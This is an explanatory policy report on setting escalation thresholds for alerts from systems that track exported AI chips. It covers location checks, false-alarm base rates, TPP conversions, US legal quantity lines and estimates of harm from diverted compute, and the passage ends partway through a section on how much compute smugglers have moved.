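# Setting escalation thresholds for AI chip-tracking alerts by the compute at stake

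## What a chip-tracking alert is and who must act on it

A chip-tracking alert is a signal, from a tracking system or from records, that an exported AI chip may not be where it should be. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and lawmakers, researchers and Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, are working on ways to check where the chips are after they leave the country. Those checks will produce alerts, most of which will probably have innocent causes, and somebody must decide which ones to pursue and how hard. An escalation threshold is a rule for how likely a diversion must be before an agency or exporter moves to a more burdensome response, such as a query to the operator, an inspection or a hold on further shipments.

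### Export controls and diversion

The controls date from 2022. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), they are meant to preserve an American lead over China and to limit military uses of AI. They cover data-center processors such as Nvidia's H100, but not the graphics cards in ordinary gaming PCs. An exporter of a controlled chip generally needs a license or other authorization from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers the rules. The application specifies a location and a user.

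Diversion means moving an export-controlled chip to a place, user or use that its authorization does not allow. Usually, a shell company in an unrestricted country buys the chips lawfully, or appears to, and sells them on through smuggling channels. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, cites a reported $120 million order for servers holding 2,400 H100s for a customer in China. The scale of diversion is far from clear. AI Frontiers, drawing on CNAS work, estimates that 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but the range is from tens of thousands to one million depending on the assumptions. This uncertainty makes any single alert harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how common diversion is.

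Some diversion involves no smuggling. An operator can keep a chip in its authorized rack and rent it over the internet to a barred company, which a location check would not detect. A BIS rule of November 2026 now restricts this practice.

### Who handles a suspicion

The exporter is the first party that must act on an alert. There may be a server builder, a distributor and a reseller between Nvidia and the final customer, and under current rules the firms at the top of that chain are responsible for a resale only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that under BIS guidance a "red flag" in a transaction also creates a duty to inquire, and a company may not shield itself by avoiding the relevant information.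 BIS published more red flags for advanced chips on 13 May 2025, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025). An alert on an exporter's own monitoring system looks very much like a red flag, so a company that runs a tracking tool probably must also read its alerts. The exporter must resolve a red flag before it proceeds with a transaction, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes about data centers that will not say who their customers are. The duty therefore applies most clearly to the next shipment, and the exporter has little control over chips it has already sold.

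BIS comes second. It can inspect sites and impose civil penalties on its own authority, including on foreign resellers. The Justice Department handles criminal cases and must secure an indictment and, for a suspect abroad, an extradition. A case can move from one agency to another midway, as the inquiry into the Singapore firm Megaspeed did in late 2025, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

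BIS has little room for extra work. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not give it enough resources for its duties. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the official cost estimate for the main tracking bill, puts the added workload at ten full-time employees, or $12 million through 2031. Those employees would finalize regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress, but the estimate does not list following up on alerts among their tasks. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favor methods in which exporters and accredited private auditors share the work with BIS, although no accreditation system exists yet.

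### How a delay-based location check works

GPS is an unreliable way to track chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* reports that a forger can fake GPS signals for about $200, and satellite signals often fail to penetrate data-center walls. The leading alternative relies on how long messages take to travel.

A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a challenge. The chip answers with a cryptographic signature made from a secret key on the silicon, which shows that the right chip has replied. The server times the exchange. Light in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than 200 × *t* / 2 kilometers. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers. Each landmark's distance limit defines a circle around it, and the chip must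 lie where the circles overlap. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at between 10 and 1,000 kilometers, which is much coarser than GPS but often good enough to establish which country a chip is in.

The method relies on the fact that an owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A smuggler who slows the replies only makes the chip look farther away or widens the area where it could be, and AI Frontiers notes that an estimate spanning the whole globe would itself look suspicious. An adversary with a fast private line can still fool the method if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds, which are well below the speed of light in fiber because of congestion and indirect routing. The verifier will then draw the circles too tightly, and the chip can appear closer than it is. IAPS regards this as a real weakness against well-equipped opponents.

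The check is much better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at showing that it has been moved. A fast reply is hard to fake, so it is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. But congestion and rerouting often slow replies, so a slow reply is only weak evidence about where the chip is.

It also works only on a chip with power and a network connection, which rules out chips in crates, warehouses or cupboards of spare parts. Avellar and Grunewald warn of limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. This gap matters because chips that pass through shell companies and resellers may well change hands before anyone switches them on. US authorities have partly addressed the problem by hiding physical trackers in selected shipments, sometimes under a warrant, according to The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Two resellers in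 China told reporters that they regularly search diverted servers for these trackers.

### Four kinds of alert

Location checks, audits and paperwork between them can raise four kinds of alert, and each has at least one innocent explanation.

| Alert | What sets it off | An innocent cause | A guilty cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | Reply times do not fit the authorized site | The data center changed its network connection | The operator moved the chips abroad |
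| Silence | A chip that used to answer stops answering | A power failure, a new firewall or a spell in storage | The chip is in transit to a barred buyer, or its new owner blocks the check |
| Tampering | A signature fails, or the reported position is impossible | A botched firmware update or repair | Someone is trying to fake or disable the check |
| Inventory mismatch | Serial numbers on site differ from the records | A clerical error or an unrecorded repair | The operator has sold the missing chips |

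The first innocent cause in the table comes from IAPS itself. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply time may mean that someone has moved the chip, or only that the connections of the data center or the wider internet have changed. IAPS treats such a change only as a reason to investigate further.

Silence is probably the hardest of the four to interpret. A silent chip is a tracked chip that has stopped answering location checks, and it looks the same whether it has burned out or is being smuggled across a border. Competent smugglers also have good reason to prefer silence, because a diverted chip that answers from the wrong country incriminates its owner, while one behind a firewall looks like any broken or unplugged chip. If they do choose silence, wrong-location alerts will mostly catch careless smugglers, and the more serious cases will be among the silent chips, mixed in with many ordinary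 equipment failures.

Poor records make inventory alerts less reliable. The quantities that BIS already holds come from license applications and export filings, which Avellar and Grunewald point out record cumulative shipments, not what is on site today. Existing rules do not generally require operators to keep inventory logs. A mismatch may therefore reflect faulty records rather than missing chips. An inventory can also match the records when chips are missing. In an alleged scheme involving people at the server maker Super Micro, dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers stood in for the missing machines.

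### Misses, wrong flags and the base rate

An enforcer can make two kinds of error, misses and wrong flags. A miss is a real diversion that nobody pursues, either because no alert came or because someone set the alert aside. A wrong flag is a response against an operator who diverted nothing. A false alert becomes a wrong flag only when the agency or exporter acts on it against the operator. If an analyst closes it after a glance at the network logs, it does almost no harm.

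Most alerts can be false even when the tracking system is fairly good. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 fleets, a fleet being the chips that one operator runs, and that 1% of them have diverted chips. Suppose the system detects 90% of diversions and raises a false alarm for 5% of lawful fleets. It would then flag 90 of the 100 diverting fleets and 495 of the 9,900 lawful ones, so only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, would be true.

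The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the share of fleets with a diversion (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the diversion probability *p*, the chance that a given alert reflects a real diversion, is

*p* = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the other inputs unchanged, perfect detection would raise *p* only from 15% to 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. If only one fleet in a thousand had diverted anything, *p* would fall below 2% at the original detection and false-alarm rates. A system that almost never misses a smuggler can therefore still produce mostly false alerts, because lawful operators vastly outnumber smugglers.

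No real figures exist for these inputs. Estimates of smuggling vary too widely to give a base rate, and nobody has run location checks on exported chips at scale for long enough to publish a false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate also means little without a stated period. If the 5% applied to each monthly check, and false alarms struck at random, about 46% of lawful fleets would trigger at least one alert in a year. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster among operators with poor connections, and other operators would see fewer.

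The 15% is an average, so it does not apply equally to every alert. A fast, correctly signed reply to a landmark server inside China has few innocent explanations, while a single chip that stops responding for a weekend has many.

### Where tracking stands in December 2026

The main bill on chip tracking is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and a bipartisan group introduced in the House within a week. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the 28 June version that the bill's House sponsor offered for the annual defense bill, allows several mechanisms: periodic audits at the approved site, attestations by an American company or another entity that Commerce deems reliable, location checks through a landmark server, and other methods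 that Commerce finds convincing. The choice of mechanism will affect the kind and number of alerts, since audits yield inventory mismatches a few times a year, while location pings can go unanswered every day. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, so a person would have to decide how to respond to an alert.

A change to the reporting duty in the *Chip Security Act* directly affects the number of alerts. The July 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required license holders to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 has a much broader trigger. It requires a report whenever the mechanisms "fail to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security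 Act* (Rehman, 2026). A persistently silent chip would therefore be enough to trigger a report, even without positive evidence of diversion.

The committee text softens this by allowing "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism first. A long grace period would screen out alerts caused by power cuts and firewall changes before they reached BIS, but it would also give a smuggler more time before BIS was alerted. The June amendment keeps the broad trigger and the grace period but changes the final rule from one that "includes" the reporting duty to one that "may include" it, so Commerce could decline to impose the duty at all.

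In early December the bill was close to becoming law, but Congress had not yet passed it. The Senate's version of the defense bill contained it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported the next day. She wrote that negotiators expected to release the package within days. Her sources described the changes to the bill as minimal, which does not settle whether the reporting duty is mandatory. The June text gives Commerce a year from enactment to issue a final rule, so a bill signed in December 2026 might produce no compulsory reports before December 2027.

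Nvidia has acted sooner. In March 2026, its trade association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him otherwise. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas specialized AI cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for Commerce Department audits, and already covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia will also check customer sites after delivery.

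The software is an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers and sends read-only data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). It supports three generations of chips but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, which appears in many smuggling reports, belongs to the older Hopper generation, so data on those chips deserve less trust. Because the data go to Nvidia, the first person to see an alert may well be an Nvidia employee rather than a federal agent. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

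None of this provides a rule for ranking the alerts. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that anomalies lead to video or on-site inspections, but they give no probability or number of chips at which an inspection becomes worthwhile, and neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have published such thresholds. An agency with a handful of spare investigators cannot open a case for every alert, and likelihood alone may not show which ones warrant a costly response, because an alert about eight silent chips may be as likely to be true as one about eight thousand.

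## Measuring the compute at stake

An agency that ranked its alerts by the number of chips would often rank them wrongly, because real fleets mix models whose speeds differ by a factor of twenty or more. It needs a common unit, and US export rules already contain one, total processing performance (TPP).

### Converting chips to TPP

TPP combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of the numbers it works on. The official definition, in the Federal Register (2025), is

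TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula includes a 2 because industry counts this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the input numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest controls.

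The rule uses a chip's speed for ordinary "dense" calculations. Datasheets often lead with the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. That figure is usually double the dense speed, so an analyst can easily overstate the TPP. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing any other TPP by 15,832 gives the number of H100-equivalents.

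National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists approximate TPPs for current hardware, calculated from manufacturers' claims. It omits the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20's commonly cited speed is 296 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, which makes its TPP 2,368.

| Hardware | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
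| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 246 |

On these figures, ten silent B300s represent more than twice as much compute as a hundred silent H20s. The last row matters to anyone reading alerts, because one tripped breaker on a GB300 rack can trigger an alert covering 246 H100-equivalents.

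For a mixed fleet, the analyst multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's TPP and adds the results. BIS should already have some of the numbers. License applicants must state the total TPP of each item they want to export, according to the regulations as posted on CustomsMobile in August 2026. Since November, exporters that ship without a license to US-headquartered recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must file monthly reports. National Law Review says these reports cover the product, its TPP, the quantity and each party's ultimate parent. Both sources are shipment records, though, and may be years old when an alert arrives.

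### Deciding which chips to count

An alert concerns particular chips, but the actual loss may be larger. An agency could count the chips that triggered the alert, all of the operator's chips, or the chips at every site under the same owner.

The chips that triggered the alert are the easiest to count, but if the alert is real, they are usually only the minimum number missing. A smuggler who has emptied one rack may have emptied others, and the remaining racks may still appear to be in order, as the dummy servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme were meant to. Counting the whole fleet can overstate the loss. A cloud company with 100,000 chips would generate a 100,000-chip alert every time a server failed, and the largest lawful operators would always be at the top of the queue. Counting all the chips under one owner makes sense when the suspicion concerns the owner, for instance because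 a shell company controls several sites, but otherwise it inflates the figure further.

None of these counts is right for every alert, and an agency does not have to choose only one. It can treat them as possible outcomes and average them according to how likely each would be if the diversion were real. That average is the compute at stake, *C*. With *q* for the probability of an outcome, *n* for the number of chips lost in it and *t* for the TPP of each chip,

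*C* = (*q*₁*n*₁ + *q*₂*n*₂ + …) × *t*.

Suppose 40 chips in a 4,000-chip fleet go silent. If this is a real diversion, there is an 80% chance that only those 40 are gone and a 20% chance that all 4,000 are. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 832 chips. If they are H100s, *C* is about 13.2 million TPP.

The 80% and 20% apply only if a diversion has happened, and are separate from the diversion probability *p*. If *p* were 15%, the expected loss from the alert as it stands would be about 125 chips. Using 125 as *C* would be wrong because later calculations multiply *C*, or the harm that follows from it, by *p*, so the alert would be discounted twice.

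In this example, 800 of the 832 chips come from the less likely outcome, the loss of the whole fleet. Each percentage point of probability given to that outcome adds almost 40 chips, so the total would be 238 at 5% and only about 80 at 1%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on this probability, which the agency is least able to observe. No published data show how often a small anomaly accompanies the loss of a whole fleet, so any starting value will be a guess.

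An analyst can improve the guess fairly easily by checking the chips that did not trigger the alert. If the other 3,960 chips all send fast, correctly signed replies on the same day, the chance that they are gone is close to zero, and *C* falls to little more than 40 chips. If their last audit was eight months ago, or if they are H100s, whose identity Nvidia's software cannot prove, an estimate of 20% may be reasonable. This is a good reason to recalculate *C* after every check.

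The same method can include the owner's other sites without letting them dominate the estimate. Suppose the owner has another 6,000 chips elsewhere, and the analyst assigns a probability of 78% to losing only the 40 chips, 20% to losing the fleet and 2% to losing everything. The expected loss rises from 832 chips to about 1,031. If evidence showed that the same manager had falsified records at both sites, the analyst would have to raise the 2% sharply.

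An average also doesn't show how the risk is spread. A certain loss of 832 chips and a one-in-five chance of losing 4,000 have similar averages, but one could be more harmful than the other, because harm may not rise in proportion to the number of chips lost. The analyst should record the separate outcomes alongside the average.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures only arithmetic speed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security does not always consider it sufficient. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for exporting some chips to China, but only if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants must also report the chip's memory capacity, its peak power use and the bandwidth of its connections to other hardware.

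Memory is probably the most serious omission from TPP. A chip that generates text has to read a model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and its memory is about 40% faster. A thousand H200s are therefore worth more to a smuggler's customer than a thousand H100s.

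Ranking fleets by memory bandwidth instead of TPP can reverse their order when one is made up of H20s. A fleet of 500 H100s has 3.3 times the TPP of a fleet of 1,000 H20s. But an H20 has about 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and an H100 about 3.35, so the H20 fleet has 2.4 times the total bandwidth. The H100s are the greater loss for training a model, but the H20s may well be for running an existing one. An H20 has about eight times as much bandwidth per unit of TPP as an H100, so an H100 fleet with more than eight times the TPP of an H20 fleet ranks higher on both measures.

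The choice of bit length can mislead in a similar way. Most of the B300's advantage over the B200 comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. At 8 bits the two chips are about equally fast, so for much training work a B300 counts as closer to 2.3 H100s than to 3.4.

TPP also doesn't measure the links between chips. A thousand chips on a fast network can train one large model together. If those chips are spread among small buyers in 125 unconnected servers, their TPP is the same but they are far less useful for training a large model, although each server can still run smaller models. An alert about complete racks therefore deserves more concern than one about the same number of chips taken singly from many machines, unless the buyer has their own networking equipment.

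Software differences are harder to quantify. An MI325X has 1.3 times the TPP of an H100, but many developers have built their tools around Nvidia's software and would need time to adapt them to AMD chips. The MI325X may therefore be less useful to a particular buyer than its TPP suggests.

TPP is still worth using because exporters already have to report it and it takes one multiplication to calculate. When two alerts have similar TPP but involve different kinds of chip, the analyst should compare memory bandwidth and networking before deciding which involves more compute.

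### Quantity lines in US rules

US rules already divide chip exports by quantity, and an agency might want to use those thresholds for its alerts. The most important of these rules is a new one on renting out chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

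An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips in a group. National Law Review calculates that exceeding the threshold takes at least 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. H20s probably do not count, because their TPP is just below one of the lower limits in the definition of a controlled chip.

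The total can include several sites, because BIS adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the links are only digital. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes them as a single pooled resource. Two unconnected sites with the same owner would apparently not be added together, because common ownership is not the test.

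BIS counts the access that covered companies receive, regardless of the size of the operator's fleet. An operator that owns 800 H100s and rents them all to a Chinese company is above the threshold, while one that owns 100,000 and rents 700 to the same company is below it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the compute they allocate to each customer group across linked sites. A data center can also cross the threshold by taking on new customers, without moving any chips, and BIS treats this as a transfer that needs authorization. Operators that were already above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license.

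An older control is based on a company's share of a data center's compute and has no minimum quantity. As BIS now interprets it, a license is required if a covered company is the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50% of the center's total compute. A site with 100 chips could therefore fall under the older control even though it is far below the new threshold.

In March 2026 the administration was considering a much broader scheme. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that under a draft rule, even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license. Such installations could be exempt if the exporter monitored the chips and the recipient accepted software that stopped the chips from being linked into a larger cluster. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 could require visits from US export control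 officials. Above that, foreign nations might have to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* specifies that these thresholds were for GB300-class chips or their equivalent. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

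Earlier that month, officials were also discussing a cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese buyer, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). The cap would have counted chips by owner, including comparable AMD chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set its thresholds in TPP. Under a license exception, exporters could send one recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), but they had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more (JD Supra). Each country in the rule's middle tier had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its country's quota through an agreement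 with Washington. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

| Line | H100-equivalents | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200,000 TPP | 202 | One shipment | Rescinded |
| 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | Access by covered companies across linked sites | In force |
| 26,900,000 TPP | 1,699 | One recipient's imports in a year | Rescinded |
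| 1,000 GB300-class chips | about 3,400 | One installation | Withdrawn draft |
| 790,000,000 TPP | about 49,900 | One country's imports | Rescinded |
| 200,000 GB300-class chips | about 682,000 | One installation | Withdrawn draft |

### Using the legal lines to sort alerts

All six lines were meant to decide who needs a license or what conditions a buyer must meet. The 12,000,000 TPP line is the best suited for reuse as an escalation threshold. It is in force, uses the right unit, and concerns computing power that reaches companies in China, where many diverted chips also go. An agency could reasonably take it as the government's own judgment of how much compute in Chinese hands is significant.

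The result for the 40 silent H100s depends heavily on the counting method. The 40 chips alone amount to 0.6 million TPP, below every line in the table. The whole fleet comes to 63 million, above both the 12,000,000 line and the old annual limit for one recipient. The expected loss of 13.2 million is just above the 12,000,000 line, and it would fall below if the chance of losing the whole fleet were 18% instead of 20%. That difference is well within the error of any estimate of that chance, so it should not decide whether to send an inspector.

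The line also does not imply that smaller diversions are harmless. The export controls on the chips themselves have no exception for low-value shipments, and sending even one H100 to China without a license is a violation. A data center can cut off a tenant within minutes, whereas a diverted chip in a buyer's own rack in China will probably keep working until it wears out. A quantity of compute that is tolerable to rent out may therefore be too much to lose permanently.

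A more basic problem is that a quantity threshold doesn't account for how likely the diversion is. Suppose one alert has 2,000 H100-equivalents at stake and a 1% chance of being real, and another has 500 at stake and a 30% chance. Only the first is above 12,000,000 TPP, but its expected loss is 20 H100-equivalents, compared with 150 for the second. An agency that prioritized alerts by the threshold would first pursue the one with the smaller expected loss.

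The thresholds also change for reasons unrelated to any particular alert. In less than two years, the government went from allowing a recipient 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license to requiring one at 12,000,000 TPP of access, though the two figures measure different things. Even if a threshold stays fixed, it takes fewer chips to cross it as chips get faster. Four GB300 racks are enough to cross the present one, so a local power failure at a modern data center could put a harmless alert in the top category.

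The 12,000,000 line can still help an agency decide which alerts to read first. An analyst could review any alert with *C* above the line on the same day, and leave smaller ones in the ordinary queue unless they come with strong evidence of diversion. A badly placed line would do little damage at that stage. Before ordering an inspection or holding a shipment, the agency would also need to know how likely the diversion is and how much harm the lost compute could do.

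## Estimating the harm of a missed diversion

The harm of a missed diversion, *L*, is the loss it causes to the controlling state, here the United States. No one can observe this loss directly, so an agency has to estimate what the new owner could do with the chips and how much worse off the United States would be as a result. For one use, training a large AI model, the agency can estimate what the chips can do fairly well with arithmetic.

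### From chips to training runs

Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A fleet supplies

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a common precision for training. At 40% utilization, one H100 running for 90 days performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The 758 H100s that just exceed the 12,000,000 TPP line for remote access would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ over the same period.

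Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That would occupy about 160,000 H100s for 90 days, more than 200 times the 758 above. Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, but larger ones may well exist, because outsiders often have to guess how much compute a run used. Epoch labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, for example, as speculative. It finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest run a year later would have needed about 800,000 H100s for 90 days.

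Less ambitious runs need far fewer chips. Epoch estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, took 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, though the true figure could be a third of that or three times as much. About 11,000 H100s could do that in 90 days, while 758 would need more than three and a half years.

These figures cover only the final run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments instead. A developer with exactly 160,000 H100s would have enough for a run the size of Grok 4's but none left for experiments on how to do it well. Training at 8 bits, on the other hand, could at best halve the number of chips needed.

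### Three shapes of the harm curve

Harm could grow with the size of a fleet in several ways. A simple formula covers the main possibilities:

*L* = *aC*^β,

where *C* is the compute at stake, *a* sets the overall level of harm and β sets the shape. Harm is proportional to compute if β is 1, rises ever more steeply if β is above 1, and flattens if β is below 1. Nobody appears to have measured β, so the exponents in this table are illustrative. Each column sets the harm from 1,000 H100-equivalents at 1.

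| Compute at stake (H100-equivalents) | Proportional (β = 1) | Rising sharply (β = 1.5) | Flattening (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

**Proportional harm** makes sense because much AI work divides into separate jobs. According to Epoch, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users). Twice as many chips can serve about twice as many users or run twice as many experiments. Diverted chips also usually add to a stock the buyer already has. If the addition is small compared with that stock, the added harm is nearly proportional to the number of chips added, even if the overall relationship is curved, so 200 extra chips do about twice the harm of 100.

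**Harm could plausibly rise sharply** with the number of chips diverted if the main danger is a rival frontier model. A thousand H100s would take about 40 years to match Grok 4's training run, so on their own they pose almost none of that danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the danger depends on how much compute a country concentrates in a single project. On this view, 100,000 chips held by one company are far worse than the same number divided among a hundred companies.

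The rise may not be so steep. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Epoch AI also judged that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5, an earlier model. The chips also don't all have to be in one place. Epoch AI expects that developers may spread training over more clusters. The sites can work separately for a while and then combine their results, which reduces the traffic between them. Several diverted fleets could therefore contribute to one large run, and the harm from each would depend on how many others the same buyer had.

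**Flattening harm** follows if each extra chip helps less than the one before. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. A buyer who goes from 1,000 to 10,000 chips would then gain as much time as one who goes from 10,000 to 100,000. For a buyer with an existing stock *S*,

time gained = *m* × log₁₀((*S* + *C*) / *S*),

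where *m* is the one to two years. Adding 758 H100-equivalents would save a buyer who already had 10,000 between 12 and 23 days, and one who had 100,000 only a day or two. The blog post was comparing countries, so applying its figure to a single buyer is a stretch. The figure itself may also be too high. The AI Futures Project expected China to be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's compute, where the blog post's rate would give 8 to 17 months.

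Small fleets also have uses that make the first few chips especially valuable, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning a published model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or a day and a half on one server with eight H100s.

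A fleet of 758 H100s could also run inference, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a published model uses 40 billion parameters per token and slow memory holds utilization to 10%, the fleet could generate about 900,000 tokens a second, enough for nearly 19,000 copies of the model working at once. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, also relies heavily on generating tokens, and separate servers can share that work.

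Military users may need very little compute. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. A letter from lawmakers, cited in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, quotes the Justice Department calling H200s "integral to modern military applications". Neither source shows what a particular lab achieved with its chips. But a harm curve based only on frontier training would put the harm from 56 chips at almost nothing, even if they were put to military use.

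For most alerts, the best starting point is probably to estimate harm in proportion to fleet size, since a typical fleet is small compared with what its eventual buyers already have. The analyst can add a fixed amount if a military user is likely, and use a steeper curve if one buyer seems to be gathering tens of thousands of chips. The choice of estimate also affects how the escalation threshold should vary with fleet size.

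### How much compute smugglers have moved

To judge what one fleet adds, an agency needs to know how much compute China already has, including smuggled chips. The most detailed estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines two methods and puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

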